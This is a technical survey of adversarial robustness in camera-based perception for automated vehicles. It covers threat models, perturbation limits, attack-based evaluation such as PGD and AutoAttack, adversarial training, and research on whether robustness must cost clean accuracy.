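# Adversarial Robustness versus Nominal Accuracy in Safety-Critical Perception

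## Nominal performance, robustness and adversarial training

Perception in an automated vehicle or robot means using sensor signals to identify and locate surrounding objects. For camera images, this is usually done by a neural network. An image classifier gives one label to a whole image, while an object detector draws a box around each object it finds and labels every box. Both are trained on large collections of labelled examples, and both have a weakness that researchers have studied since about 2013. An attacker can alter an image very slightly, or place a printed pattern in the scene, and make the network give a wrong answer where a human would have no difficulty. Such an input is called an adversarial example, and adversarial robustness is a network's ability to give the right answer despite it.

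A neural network that finds pedestrians in camera images should miss few people, both on an ordinary day and when someone has altered the scene or tampered with the signal. The first demand concerns nominal performance, meaning how well a perception function works on inputs that nobody has manipulated, including those with bad weather or unusual scenes. A network can do well on ordinary images and fail almost completely under attack. *PBCAT* (Li, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) tested Faster R-CNN, a common detector, on images of a human figure rendered into street and indoor backgrounds. The detector scored 86.4 out of 100 on the clean version, but 0.2 when the figure wore AdvTexture, a clothing pattern that other researchers had optimised to defeat person detectors. Printed cloth under real light usually works less well for the attacker than such digital renderings, but the same detector also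 often failed on videos of real people in such clothes.

The score in that test is average precision, the usual measure for detectors. A predicted box counts as correct if it overlaps a true box sufficiently. For AP50, which Li and colleagues report, the area the two boxes share must be at least half of the area they cover together. A detector that reports objects at lower confidence finds more of the people present but also raises more false alarms, and average precision summarises its performance across these confidence thresholds in one number. Mean average precision, or mAP, is the average of this number over all classes of object, and clean mAP is the mAP on unmanipulated images. None of these scores is a miss rate, so a detector with an AP50 of 96 does not necessarily overlook 4% of pedestrians. AP50 also gives a distant pedestrian on the pavement the same weight as a child in the lane.

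Road-vehicle engineering divides responsibility for such failures among three disciplines. Functional safety (ISO 26262) covers hazards from malfunctioning electrical or electronic systems. Safety of the intended functionality, or SOTIF (ISO 21448), covers hazards from a system that works as built but not well enough, such as a network that overlooks a pedestrian at dusk. Cybersecurity engineering (ISO/SAE 21434) covers the protection of a vehicle's electronic systems against deliberate attack. The adversarial outfit is hard to classify because the network works as built, yet somebody intended the failure. *Towards Robust Sensing for Autonomous Vehicles* (Modas, Sanchez-Matilla and colleagues, 2020) separates physical attacks, which change the environment, from on-signal attacks, which change the data after the sensor has captured them. It leaves on-signal attacks to cybersecurity, because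 an attacker who can rewrite the camera's data already has complete access to the system. Whichever discipline is responsible, an overlooked pedestrian counts toward the same hazard budget, the total rate of a hazardous event that engineers judge tolerable.

### Threat models and perturbation limits

A claim that a network is robust is meaningful only if it specifies what the network is robust against. A threat model does this by stating assumptions about what an attacker can change, by how much, and with what knowledge of the system. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) also includes the attacker's goal, which in road scenes may be to hide an object, make the network detect one that does not exist, or make it mistake a stop sign for a speed limit sign. The paper argues for stating the threat model because no experiment could refute a claim of robustness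 without one.

The usual terms for what an attacker knows about a model come from security. In a white-box attack, the attacker knows everything about the model, including its parameters. In a black-box attack, the attacker can at most submit inputs and observe outputs. Gray-box attacks lie between the two. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, considers black-box attacks the most practical and attributes the interest in white-box attacks to the need to test systems against the worst adversary. Carlini and colleagues hold that a defence should never depend on the secrecy of its own algorithm. This is an old rule in cryptography, and it makes sense for a product that an attacker can buy and take apart.

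The perturbation limit, written ε, sets how much an attacker may change an image. Most research on classifiers uses an ℓ∞ ("ell-infinity") limit, which caps the change to each pixel value, and the most common setting on small images is ε = 8/255. A digital colour image stores every pixel as three numbers from 0 to 255, for red, green and blue. With ε = 8/255, the attacker may raise or lower each number by at most 8, about 3% of the range, so a value of 120 can end anywhere from 112 to 128. The attacker may change all the numbers at once and choose the direction for each. An image in CIFAR-10, a standard test set of tiny pictures in ten classes, has 32 by 32 pixels and hence 3,072 such numbers. Lechner, Amini and colleagues (2022) remark in *Revisiting the Adversarial Robustness-Accuracy Tradeoff in Robot Learning* that people usually see either no difference or a little noise at this limit.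 The limit has to be small for the test to make sense. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) point out in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* that an attacker who may shift each value by more than half its range can turn any picture into a uniform grey, which no classifier could label.

A physical attacker can drastically change a small area of what a camera records, but not every pixel. A patch is a printed pattern that covers part of an object, such as a sticker on a sign. An adversarial texture, like the clothing above, covers most of an object's surface. Both are plainly visible, and their perturbation limit restricts which pixels may change more than how much they may change.

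Carlini and colleagues concede that the ℓ∞ setting is "highly limited" as a model of real threats, but defend it because a model that fails against tiny changes will almost certainly fail against realistic attacks too. A model that withstands tiny changes may still fail against realistic attacks. Li and colleagues tested AdvTexture on three detectors trained to resist small changes across all pixels. Two scored about 30, compared with roughly zero for their standard counterparts, but the third, DN-DETR, scored 0.0.

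### Measuring robust accuracy

Clean accuracy is the share of unmanipulated test inputs that a classifier labels correctly. Robust accuracy is the share it still labels correctly under a stated attack and perturbation limit. Because the attacker can leave an input unchanged, robust accuracy cannot exceed clean accuracy on the same inputs.

Ideally, robust accuracy would count only the images for which no permitted change causes an error. Lechner and colleagues note that deciding this exactly is NP-hard and infeasible for networks of ordinary size. Researchers instead run an attack and count the images on which it fails to cause an error. Because an attack can miss changes that would cause errors, the published figure is an upper bound, and a weak attack inflates it.

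The standard attack is projected gradient descent, or PGD: from a starting point at or near the original image, it computes how the model's error responds to each pixel value and moves every value a small step in the direction that increases the error. After each step it pulls any value that has gone past the perturbation limit back inside, and it repeats this for a fixed number of steps. (The fast gradient sign method, FGSM, is the crude version that takes a single step of full size.)

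*Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) introduced AutoAttack, which runs four attacks with fixed settings: two forms of PGD with automatic step sizes, a search for the smallest perturbation that changes the predicted label, and a random search that needs no gradients. AutoAttack counts the model as failing on an image if any of the four succeeds.

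A model's measured robust accuracy depends heavily on the attack used to test it. An adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network from Mądry and colleagues, tested with perturbations of up to 8/255, labels 87.3% of clean images correctly, 56.1% under FGSM, 50.0% under PGD with seven steps and 45.8% under PGD with twenty. Croce and Hein tested a version of the model with nearly the same clean accuracy and reduced its robust accuracy to 44.04%. The original evaluation of this model held up well compared with some others. Of the 49 models without random components that Croce and Hein examined, 13 scored more than 10 percentage points below the robust accuracy reported in their original papers, and 8 of those scored more than 30 points below. One CIFAR-10 defence with a reported robust accuracy of 31.4% had a true robust accuracy of zero.

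Many of these failures have a numerical cause. PGD follows the gradient of the model's error. When a network is extremely confident in its answer, that gradient becomes so small that the computer rounds it to zero, and the attack has no direction to follow. A network by Atzmon and colleagues kept 79.67% accuracy under this kind of PGD attack but 40.22% under the full ensemble. Croce and Hein showed that dividing its output scores by a constant, which changes none of its decisions, made PGD work again. The network had resisted one method of attack, but it was less robust than that result suggested. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) similarly argue in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* that robustness has not increased if adversarial examples take ten seconds to find instead of one.

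AutoAttack has since become the standard attack for measuring robustness. RobustBench, the main public leaderboard for hardened classifiers, lists each model's accuracy under AutoAttack alongside its lowest known robust accuracy, according to *Reliable Robustness Evaluation via Automatically Constructed Attack Ensembles* (2022). The newest model on RobustBench dates from 2024, according to *VanillaBench* (2026), so the leaderboard doesn't show how robust the latest networks are. Robust accuracies from before 2020 that rest on PGD alone are somewhat suspect, and two figures are comparable only if they share the same test set, attack, and type and size of perturbation limit.

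### Adversarial training

Standard training fits a model to unmanipulated examples only. In the notation of Mądry and colleagues, x is an image, y its correct label, θ the network's parameters and L the loss, a number that grows as the network's answer gets worse. Standard training looks for the parameters that make the expected loss over the data as small as possible:

$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\big[\,L(\theta, x, y)\,\big]$$

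Adversarial training puts an opponent inside the brackets. Before the loss counts, the opponent may add to the image any change δ from the set S of permitted changes, and he picks the one that hurts most:

$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\,\max_{\delta \in S} L(\theta, x+\delta, y)\,\Big]$$

The inner maximisation is an attack on the network, and the outer minimisation is ordinary training on whatever the attack produces. In practice the procedure alternates between them:

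1. Draw a batch of labelled images from the training set.
2. Inner step: for each image, start from a random point within the perturbation limit and run PGD against the network as it currently stands. For CIFAR-10, Mądry and colleagues used seven steps of size 2 with a limit of 8, on the 0–255 scale.
3. Outer step: compute the loss on the altered images, with their original correct labels, and adjust the parameters to reduce it.
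4. Go back to the first step. The network has changed, so the attack has to begin afresh.

It is not obvious that this should work, because the attack in the inner step finds only an approximate maximum. Danskin's theorem guarantees that improving the network at the exact worst point also improves the whole objective, but real networks violate its assumptions. Mądry and colleagues relied instead on experiments, in which the loss on attacked images fell steadily during training and PGD runs from many random starting points ended at very similar values. But an inner step that takes little computation can ruin the result. Networks trained against one-step FGSM at the larger limits learned to recognise that manipulation and had no resistance to PGD.

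An ordinary parameter update needs one forward and one backward pass through the network. Each PGD step adds another such pair, so training with seven steps takes eight pairs, or roughly eight times the computation per update. Li and colleagues used a faster method, FreeAT, which computes the gradients for the attack and for the parameters in the same backward pass. They describe the computation needed to train their detector as comparable to that of standard training. Adversarially trained models also need to be larger, and in a vehicle a larger network takes more processing time on every frame. When Mądry and colleagues trained small networks against PGD, some gave every image the same label, although the same networks could learn the task from clean images.

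Adversarial training also lowers accuracy on clean images. The CIFAR-10 network reached 95.2% on them after standard training but 87.3% after adversarial training. Part of the reason may be that the adversarial objective counts only the loss on the worst-case version of each image, which is almost never the unaltered one. Reducing this loss lowers an upper bound on the clean-image loss, but the objective provides no incentive to reduce the clean-image loss any further below that bound. Later variants such as TRADES restore a separate term for clean images, which lets engineers set the balance between accuracy and robustness.

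### Opponents and weather

Engineers also call a perception system robust when it copes with fog, a dirty lens or a street unlike any in its training data. This natural robustness belongs to nominal performance, and it differs from adversarial robustness in who or what selects the difficulty. Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019), in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*, define corruption robustness as an average:

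$$\mathbb{E}_{c \sim C}\big[\,P(f(c(x)) = y)\,\big]$$

Here f is the classifier and c is a corruption, such as snow or motion blur, that occurs with its real-world frequency. Adversarial robustness replaces the average over corruptions with the worst permitted change for the particular classifier. Fog isn't chosen to exploit a classifier's weaknesses, but it alters the image far more than a limit of 8/255 would allow. Hendrycks and Dietterich's test set, ImageNet-C, applies 15 kinds of noise, blur, weather and digital distortion at five levels of severity each, and many of them are obvious at a glance.

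Carlini and colleagues observe that random testing is a poor way to find rare failures. If a system fails once in a billion cases, a million random trials have just under a 0.1% chance of exposing a failure. A deliberate search by an attacker that finds nothing is much stronger evidence, and it covers accidental disturbances as well as intended ones, but only within the perturbation limit. That limit includes sensor noise of a few brightness levels but not snow, darkness or an unfamiliar junction.

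Whether hardening helps beyond the limit has to be tested, and the results are mixed. Hendrycks and Dietterich found that one adversarial defence, which attackers had already learned to bypass, made predictions considerably steadier under common disturbances such as slight blur or a shift in brightness. But *Are Adversarial Robustness and Common Perturbation Robustness Independent Attributes?* (2019) reviews earlier work proving that networks can resist random noise and remain open to attack. Lechner and colleagues used summer and winter images to train networks to steer a simulated car, then tested them in autumn and at night. None of the adversarially trained networks could handle the unfamiliar conditions. Neither clean mAP on a fair-weather test set nor a score under attack can therefore replace testing a pedestrian detector in rain and darkness.

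## Whether the loss of accuracy is unavoidable

Adversarial training lowered the clean accuracy of Mądry and colleagues' CIFAR-10 network by about eight percentage points, and researchers disagree about the cause of such losses. Some argue that an attacker can reverse part of the evidence that makes a classifier accurate, so no training method can use that evidence safely. Others hold that accurate and robust classifiers exist for ordinary image tasks and that current training fails to find them. If training is the cause, engineers can recover the lost accuracy with more data or a better method, but if the data is the cause, they need better evidence, for example from another sensor, or must assume a weaker attacker.

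### A task in which accuracy and robustness conflict

Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, constructed a classification task that is simple enough to analyse completely. Each example has a label y, which is +1 or −1 with equal probability, and d + 1 numerical features:

$$x_1 = \begin{cases} +y & \text{with probability } p \\ -y & \text{with probability } 1-p \end{cases} \qquad\quad x_2,\dots,x_{d+1} \sim \mathcal{N}(\eta y,\, 1)$$

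The strong feature x₁ gives the right label with probability p. Each of the d weak features is a random number with standard deviation 1 and a mean shifted very slightly, by η, from zero towards the label. The attacker may shift every feature by up to ε. This cannot change the sign of the strong feature if ε is below 1, but an ε of 2η is enough to move the mean of every weak feature to the wrong side of zero.

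Suppose p is 0.95, there are 10,000 weak features, and η is 3/√d, or 0.03. A single weak feature has the correct sign only about 51% of the time. The average of all 10,000 has a mean of 0.03 in the direction of the correct label and a standard deviation of 0.01. The mean is therefore three standard deviations from zero, and a classifier that follows the average's sign is right 99.9% of the time. An attacker who can shift each feature by up to 0.06 can move the mean to −0.03, which reduces that classifier's accuracy to 0.1%. A classifier that uses only the strong feature is right 95% of the time with or without the attack.

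No cleverer classifier can escape the conflict. Tsipras and colleagues prove that if clean accuracy is at least 1 − δ, and the attacker's limit is at least 2η, then

$$\text{robust accuracy} \;\le\; \frac{p}{1-p}\,\delta$$

With p = 0.95 the factor is 19, so a classifier with 96% clean accuracy can have at most 76% robust accuracy, and one with 99% clean accuracy can have at most 19%.

The cap arises because the attack makes inputs of one class look like inputs of the other. An attacked input typically has a strong feature that indicates the correct class and weak features that indicate the wrong one. No classifier can distinguish it from an unmanipulated input of the other class whose strong feature happens to be wrong. The strong and weak features conflict in about 5% of inputs without an attack, and in those cases the weak features are nearly always correct. The attack raises the share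 of conflicting inputs to about 95% and makes their weak features nearly always wrong. Every percentage point of clean accuracy above 95% therefore lowers the cap on robust accuracy by 19 points.

The theorem holds for any amount of training data. For this task, Tsipras and colleagues show that adversarial training makes a simple linear classifier rely on the strong feature, which gives it an accuracy of p with or without an attack. But accuracy and robustness conflict only when several conditions hold together. The robust evidence must sometimes be wrong, because if p were 1, the strong feature alone would give perfect accuracy. The fragile evidence must contain information that the robust evidence lacks, and the attacker must be able to reverse it. Finally, nothing else in the input can show which is right when the two disagree.

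### Non-robust features

Whether photographs contain such fragile evidence is an empirical question. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, use the word "feature" for any function f that assigns a number to an image. A feature is useful if it correlates with the label, and robustly useful if the correlation survives the worst permitted perturbation:

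$$\text{useful: } \mathbb{E}\big[y\, f(x)\big] \ge \rho > 0 \qquad\quad \text{robustly useful: } \mathbb{E}\Big[\min_{\delta \in S}\, y\, f(x+\delta)\Big] \ge \gamma > 0$$

A non-robust feature helps a network classify ordinary images, but small adversarial perturbations can remove its usefulness. To test whether a network could learn from such features alone, Ilyas and colleagues took each CIFAR-10 training image, picked a target class at random, perturbed the image slightly until a standard network assigned it to that class, and labelled it with that class. To a person, the resulting training set looks mislabelled, with a picture of a dog labelled as a ship, for example. A new network trained on this set still classified 63.3% of ordinary test images correctly, compared with 95.3% for a network trained on the original set and 10% for guessing. The new network must have learned mostly from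 the perturbations, and what it learned also applied to unperturbed images.

Ilyas and colleagues acknowledge that a small part of that accuracy may come from robust features that the perturbations happened to strengthen. A stricter version of the experiment, which is less open to this objection, used a fixed rule to choose the target class from the original class. Every dog was relabeled as a ship, so the visible content consistently pointed to the wrong answer. The network still reached 43.7% accuracy.

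Later papers question how much non-robust features explain. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) describes "adversarial bugs", which exploit blind spots in one set of trained weights and do not directly use features of the data. Removing a bug need not reduce clean accuracy, because the network gained nothing from it. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) disputes that non-robust features are generally useful, because if they were, a network should be able to learn good representations from them alone. *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) hypothesises that many non-robust features respond to small but informative parts of visible objects, such as a cat's whiskers. If that is right, hardening a network may discard details that people also use.

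Prach and Lampert (2024), in *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification*, consider the definition by Ilyas and colleagues too general and instead look for fragile evidence in fixed directions of the data. If images vary very little along a direction, a small perturbation can overwrite the signal there. They sorted the 3,072 directions in which CIFAR-10 images can vary from most to least variation. Removing the 512 strongest left only about 2% of the variance, yet a standard network trained on that remainder reached about 85% test accuracy. A network trained on only the weakest 1,024 directions, which hold 0.02% of the variance, still reached about 39%.

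Prach and Lampert also built a version of the dataset from only the 16 strongest directions and those beyond the 512th. Standard training on it reached 86% accuracy, while robust training reached a robust accuracy of only 35%. Much of the evidence a robust classifier can learn from therefore seems to lie in the omitted directions. CIFAR-10 contains much useful but fragile evidence, but this doesn't mean that its robust evidence is insufficient. Ilyas and colleagues themselves describe a task in which non-robust features arise in the same way, but a perfectly accurate and perfectly robust classifier exists.

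### Boundary error and the TRADES loss

Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2019), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*, split the errors that a classifier makes under attack into two kinds:

$$R_{\text{rob}}(f) \;=\; R_{\text{nat}}(f) + R_{\text{bdy}}(f)$$

The natural error is the share of unmanipulated inputs that the classifier gets wrong. The boundary error is the share that it gets right but that lie within ε of its decision boundary, where its answer changes. Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020) found in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness* that adversarial training on CIFAR-10 raised the natural error from 6.2% to 16.5% and lowered the boundary error, measured with ten-step PGD, from 93.8% to 40.0%.

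Zhang and colleagues illustrate the conflict with points on a line from 0 to 1, whose labels alternate between negative and positive in strips of width ε. A classifier that follows every strip has a natural error of zero and a robust error of 100%, because every point lies within ε of a strip with the other label. A classifier that always answers "positive" is useless but more robust, because it is wrong only half the time, with or without an attack. The result depends entirely on the ratio of the strip width to ε. If the strips were ten times as wide, only about a fifth of the points would lie within ε of a boundary, and the most accurate classifier would also be the most robust.

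The decomposition leads to a training objective, TRADES, which penalises the two kinds of error separately:

$$\min_f\; \mathbb{E}\Big[\,\phi\big(f(X)\,Y\big) \;+\; \max_{\|X'-X\|\le\varepsilon} \phi\big(f(X)\,f(X')/\lambda\big)\Big]$$

In this formula, f(X) is a score whose sign gives the predicted label, X′ is an altered copy of the image X, and φ is a penalty that grows as the product inside it becomes more negative. The left-hand term penalises wrong answers on original images. The right-hand term penalises the network for giving an altered image a different answer from its original, whether or not the original answer was correct. This pushes the decision boundary away from the data. A large λ favours accuracy over robustness. In the strip example, the solution approaches the classifier that follows every strip as λ grows, and the one that always answers "positive" as λ shrinks to zero.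 Yang and colleagues, among others, put a weight β on the right-hand term instead, so a large β favours robustness.

The decomposition is an identity, so it does not prove that one kind of error must rise when the other falls. When Yang and colleagues raised β from 1 to 3 on CIFAR-10, robust accuracy rose from 43.66% to 46.63% and clean accuracy from 84.96% to 85.55%. The gain in clean accuracy is small and could be due to chance, but if both scores can improve together, the network with β = 1 had not reached an inherent limit.

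### How far apart the classes lie

A conflict like the one in the strip example can arise only if the attacker can alter images of different classes so that they become identical. Yang and colleagues tested whether this is possible in four standard datasets. For each image, they found the closest image with a different label, measuring distance as the largest difference in any one pixel value on a scale from 0 to 1.

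| Dataset | Usual perturbation limit | Smallest distance within the training set | Smallest distance from test to training set |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 0.1 | 0.737 | 0.812 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.031 | 0.212 | 0.220 |
| SVHN (house numbers) | 0.031 | 0.094 | 0.110 |
| Restricted ImageNet | 0.005 | 0.180 | 0.224 |

In CIFAR-10, the closest pair of images differs by 54 brightness levels out of 255 in at least one pixel value. An attacker who may change each image by up to 8 levels can reduce that difference by 16 levels. These figures exclude a few duplicate or very noisy images.

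Yang and colleagues prove that if images of different classes always lie at least 2r apart, a perfect classifier exists for any perturbation limit below r. Their proof constructs one that assigns an image to the class with the nearest member. An unmanipulated image is at distance zero from its own class and at least 2r from every other. A perturbation smaller than r changes each of these distances by less than r, so the image's own class remains the nearest. The classifier's scores also change only gradually as the image changes, a property called local Lipschitzness. In their experiments, the most robust networks had this property to the highest degree. Yang and colleagues conclude that the trade-off is not intrinsic to image classification. They consider the task of Tsipras and colleagues unrealistic because its classes follow normal distributions, which have no outer limit and therefore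 overlap, and because the attacker can shift each feature by the full distance between the two class means.

The measurements are weaker evidence against Tsipras and colleagues than they appear, because a finite sample from the task with 10,000 weak features would also pass this test. Two examples of opposite classes in that task typically differ by more than 5 in at least one feature by chance, while the attacker needs a limit of only 0.06. When many pixels vary at random, the largest single difference is always big, so it does not measure how faint the evidence for the class is. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that their measurements concern the images in the datasets and do not imply perfect accuracy and robustness on the whole distribution they come from, though they expect both to be achievable on the test sets.

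Human vision is another argument that a classifier can be both accurate and robust. Prach and Lampert point out that people recognise the objects in such images even after small perturbations. Tsipras and colleagues note, however, that people score lower than the best networks on some benchmarks, possibly because the networks use fragile evidence that people do not respond to. Human performance therefore shows that robust vision is possible at a human level, but not that a network could keep an advantage over people, such as better detection of distant figures in poor light, once it has to ignore faint signals.

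### Why training may not find a classifier that exists

Yang and colleagues construct their classifier using every possible member of every class, but a real network learns from a finite training set. Robustness can require a much larger training set than accuracy. In *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data*, Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues (2018) study two classes of points, normally distributed around opposite centres in d dimensions. They set the variance so that one labelled example is enough to learn a classifier with at most 1% error. A number of examples proportional to ε²√d is enough to reach 1% error under attack. With fewer than ε²√d/log d examples, up to a constant factor, no algorithm can learn a classifier that does much better than guessing under attack.

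A linear classifier multiplies each input value by a weight and adds up the results. An attacker who can shift every value by ε can lower the total by ε times the sum of the weights' absolute values. With a single training example, the weights are mostly random error. The contributions of these errors largely cancel on ordinary inputs, but the attacker can make them all count in the same direction. Averaging more examples shrinks the errors until the true signal outweighs what the attacker can subtract.

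The size of this penalty depends on the data. Schmidt and colleagues analyse a similar task in which every value is either +1 or −1. A classifier that first rounds each value to the nearer of the two undoes the perturbation and needs no additional examples. MNIST images resemble this case because they are almost entirely black and white, and adding a rounding step to the network greatly reduced the amount of data needed for robustness. Camera images of streets contain many intermediate pixel values, so results on MNIST are a poor guide to them.

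Prach and Lampert prove that, for any training set size, there is a family of tasks in which a perfectly robust classifier exists and perfect clean accuracy is easy to learn, yet no learning algorithm achieves an average robust accuracy of 51% or more. In these tasks, every feature but one is clearly +1 or −1, and an arbitrary rule assigns a label to each combination of them. The remaining feature is tiny and always has the same sign as the label. A standard learner can rely on the tiny feature alone, but an attacker can erase it, so a robust learner has to learn the rule one combination at a time. With 50,000 training examples, the size of the CIFAR-10 training set, 23 features are enough, because the other 22 have about 4.2 million combinations and the training set covers at most 1.2% of them. Real images are far more regular than an arbitrary rule, so this worst-case result is not an estimate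 for cameras.

Adversarial training on finite data can also reduce clean accuracy when accuracy and robustness do not conflict. In *Adversarial Training Can Hurt Generalization*, Raghunathan, Xie and colleagues (2019) construct a problem where the best predictor is both accurate and robust, but adversarial training on a limited sample gives worse clean accuracy than standard training. *Understanding and Mitigating the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Accuracy* (2020), by the same group, analyses the effect in linear regression.

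A regression with three inputs illustrates how this can happen. Suppose the right answer is always the sum of the first two inputs, and the third is irrelevant. The only training example is (1, 0, 0), with the answer 1. Many sets of weights fit it, and a method that selects the smallest gives (1, 0, 0), which wrongly ignores the second input. Adversarial training adds an altered copy, (0, 1, 1), whose correct answer is also 1. The smallest weights that fit both examples are (1, ½, ½). The weight on the second input is now halfway to its correct value, but the irrelevant third input also has weight. If the inputs vary independently around zero, with a variance of 1 for the second and 10 for the third, the mean squared error on ordinary data rises from 1 to 2.75. The true weights (1, 1, 0) also fit both examples, but there was too little data to identify them.

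Raghunathan and colleagues report that robust self-training, which also uses unlabelled examples, mostly removes the loss of accuracy in their constructed problem. Tsipras and colleagues found that adversarial training raised clean accuracy when there were few training images, most clearly on MNIST, because the altered copies of the images acted as additional data. With more images, it lowered clean accuracy, as it usually does.

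Experiments on CIFAR-10 are consistent with the limited-data explanation. Yang and colleagues' adversarially trained network correctly labelled 99.84% of clean training images but only 83.51% of clean test images. Its robust accuracy was 50 percentage points lower on the test set than on the training set. Dropout, a standard technique that randomly switches off parts of a network during training, narrowed both gaps. The network had enough capacity to be accurate and robust on the training images, but that performance did not carry over to new images.

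This also bears on the argument that robust networks fail because they are too small. Bubeck and Sellke (2021) prove, for a broad class of data, that fitting noisy training examples with a smooth function takes about d times as many parameters as just fitting them, where d is the number of input values. The lecture notes *Kernels, Data & Physics* (2023) similarly conclude that robust training needs a lot of data and parameters. A larger network makes a smooth fit possible but does not guarantee correct answers between the training examples. Prach and Lampert trained networks whose outputs provably cannot change faster than their inputs. These networks fitted the CIFAR-10 training set almost perfectly, even under perturbations, but did much worse on test images. Size therefore did not limit those networks, although Prach and Lampert expect that much larger training sets would also require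 larger networks.

### Explanations from 2025 and 2026

Some recent papers look for the cause of the accuracy loss in how adversarial training treats the most difficult images. Wang and Liu (2025), in *Failure Cases Are Better Learned But Boundary Says Sorry*, compared a CIFAR-10 network's raw output scores on clean and attacked versions of the same image. After adversarial training, the scores changed less for images on which the attack succeeded than for those on which it failed. Wang and Liu conclude that the network had learned the difficult images too rigidly, rather than too poorly as is commonly thought. In their account, it treated every perturbation as noise, and its decision boundary ended up in the wrong place. Their method instead trains the network so that its outputs change smoothly with the perturbation. However, the successful attacks may have needed only small changes in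 the scores because those images already lay close to the boundary, regardless of how well the network had learned them.

In *Robust Alignment*, Wang, Ye and colleagues (2026) identified the CIFAR-10 images that the network labelled correctly but could be made to mislabel with a perturbation of less than 0.8/255, a tenth of the usual limit. Weakening the training perturbations for these images barely changed robust accuracy and, at a suitable strength, improved clean accuracy. Weakening them for all the other images sharply reduced robustness. Part of the usual loss of clean accuracy therefore seems avoidable without giving up robustness. The experiment used one small network and tiny images, so the avoidable part could be larger or smaller elsewhere.

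*Sparse Fine-Tuning for Parameter-Efficient Adversarial Training* (Wang, Ding and Wang, 2026) reports that 5% of the parameters in a large pretrained network accounted for 67.7% of the total gradient during adversarial training. Setting these to zero reduced robust accuracy from 43.60% to 3.70%, while setting a random 5% to zero reduced it only to 39.48%. The paper proposes retraining only the high-gradient parameters and leaving the rest as standard training set them. However, setting the high-gradient parameters to zero also reduced clean accuracy from 85.04% to 29.82%, so accuracy and robustness depend largely on the same parameters. The paper still cites the accounts of Tsipras and colleagues and Ilyas and colleagues as the main explanations of the trade-off. Improved training methods show that some of the loss was unnecessary, but they can't rule out a smaller, inherent loss.

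### Road scenes and the perturbation limit

Yang and colleagues measured four datasets, none of which consists of driving scenes, and they warn that curated benchmarks may give a false sense of security. Street images probably include cases in which an attacker can make different classes indistinguishable. A pedestrian in dark clothing at dusk may differ from the background by only a few brightness levels. With a limit of 8/255, an attacker can lighten the figure by 8 levels and darken the background by 8, which erases any contrast of up to 16 levels. No detector could then find the person from that image alone. Adversarial training would label nearly identical images as a pedestrian in one case and an empty road in the other, so the detector would have to miss such people or raise false alarms. The same limit creates no such conflict for a pedestrian who stands out by 100 levels in daylight.

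Whether a loss is inherent thus depends on how ε compares with the faintest contrast that matters for safety. If ε is too large, training teaches the model to ignore real differences. Tramèr and colleagues (2020) demonstrate this excessive invariance in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*. After they made small changes to images, human labellers assigned a different class, but hardened models kept their original answers. Those answers count as correct in robust accuracy, which is calculated on the assumption that no change within ε alters the correct label. Measuring distances between existing images, as in the table above, cannot test this assumption, because the nearest image that a person would label differently may not be in the dataset.

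The conflict that Tsipras and colleagues describe also depends on the type of attack. It requires an attacker who can shift every feature slightly, which a patch cannot do. In their task, a patch would correspond to an attacker who can change one feature by any amount. Relying on the single strong feature would then be dangerous. An average of the 10,000 weak features would hardly move, provided that it limits how much each one can contribute. The theorem therefore does not show that protection against patches has to reduce clean accuracy.

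The arguments about limited data probably apply more strongly to road scenes than to the benchmarks. A colour image of 1,920 by 1,080 pixels has about 6.2 million values, compared with 3,072 in CIFAR-10. If the √d rule of Schmidt and colleagues held for such images, the same robustness would take about 45 times as many examples. The rule is unlikely to hold in this form, because neighbouring pixels in a photograph are far from independent. Still, a driving dataset may contain millions of cars but only a few hundred wheelchair users, so a detector that could in principle learn to recognise both robustly may have enough examples only for the cars.

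## How much accuracy image classifiers lose, and what reduces the loss

Mądry and colleagues' CIFAR-10 network lost about eight percentage points of clean accuracy, but that is a single network from 2017. *VanillaBench* compares all 186 hardened classifiers in RobustBench's four tracks with standard classifiers for the same images. Each track combines a dataset with a perturbation limit. CIFAR-100 has as many tiny images as CIFAR-10 but in 100 classes, and ImageNet has larger photographs in 1,000 classes. Three tracks use an ℓ∞ limit, which caps each change to an image separately, and the fourth uses an ℓ2 limit, which caps the combined size of all the changes. At an ℓ2 limit of 0.5, an attacker who spreads the change evenly over a CIFAR-10 image can shift each value by only about 2 levels out of 255.

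| Track | Models | Mean clean accuracy | Mean robust accuracy | Mean gap to best standard model (points) | Mean gap to same or similar architecture (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ 8/255 | 98 | 87.5% | 53.4% | −12.0 | −7.6 |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ2 0.5 | 20 | 91.8% | 76.4% | −7.7 | −3.5 |
| CIFAR-100, ℓ∞ 8/255 | 38 | 66.6% | 32.1% | −29.5 | −17.5 |
| ImageNet, ℓ∞ 4/255 | 30 | 73.1% | 46.7% | −17.9 | −8.5 |

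The ten most robust models in each track lose less accuracy than the average, trailing the best standard model by 5.9 and 5.7 points on the two CIFAR-10 tracks, 21.2 on CIFAR-100 and 13.1 on ImageNet. The most robust models on the leaderboard also tend to be more accurate than the rest, because better methods have raised both accuracy and robustness. CIFAR-100 has the largest loss by every measure. It has 500 training images per class, compared with 5,000 in CIFAR-10, which fits the view that robust training needs more data. Its classes are also harder to tell apart, which may also contribute to the loss.

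### Why the baseline matters

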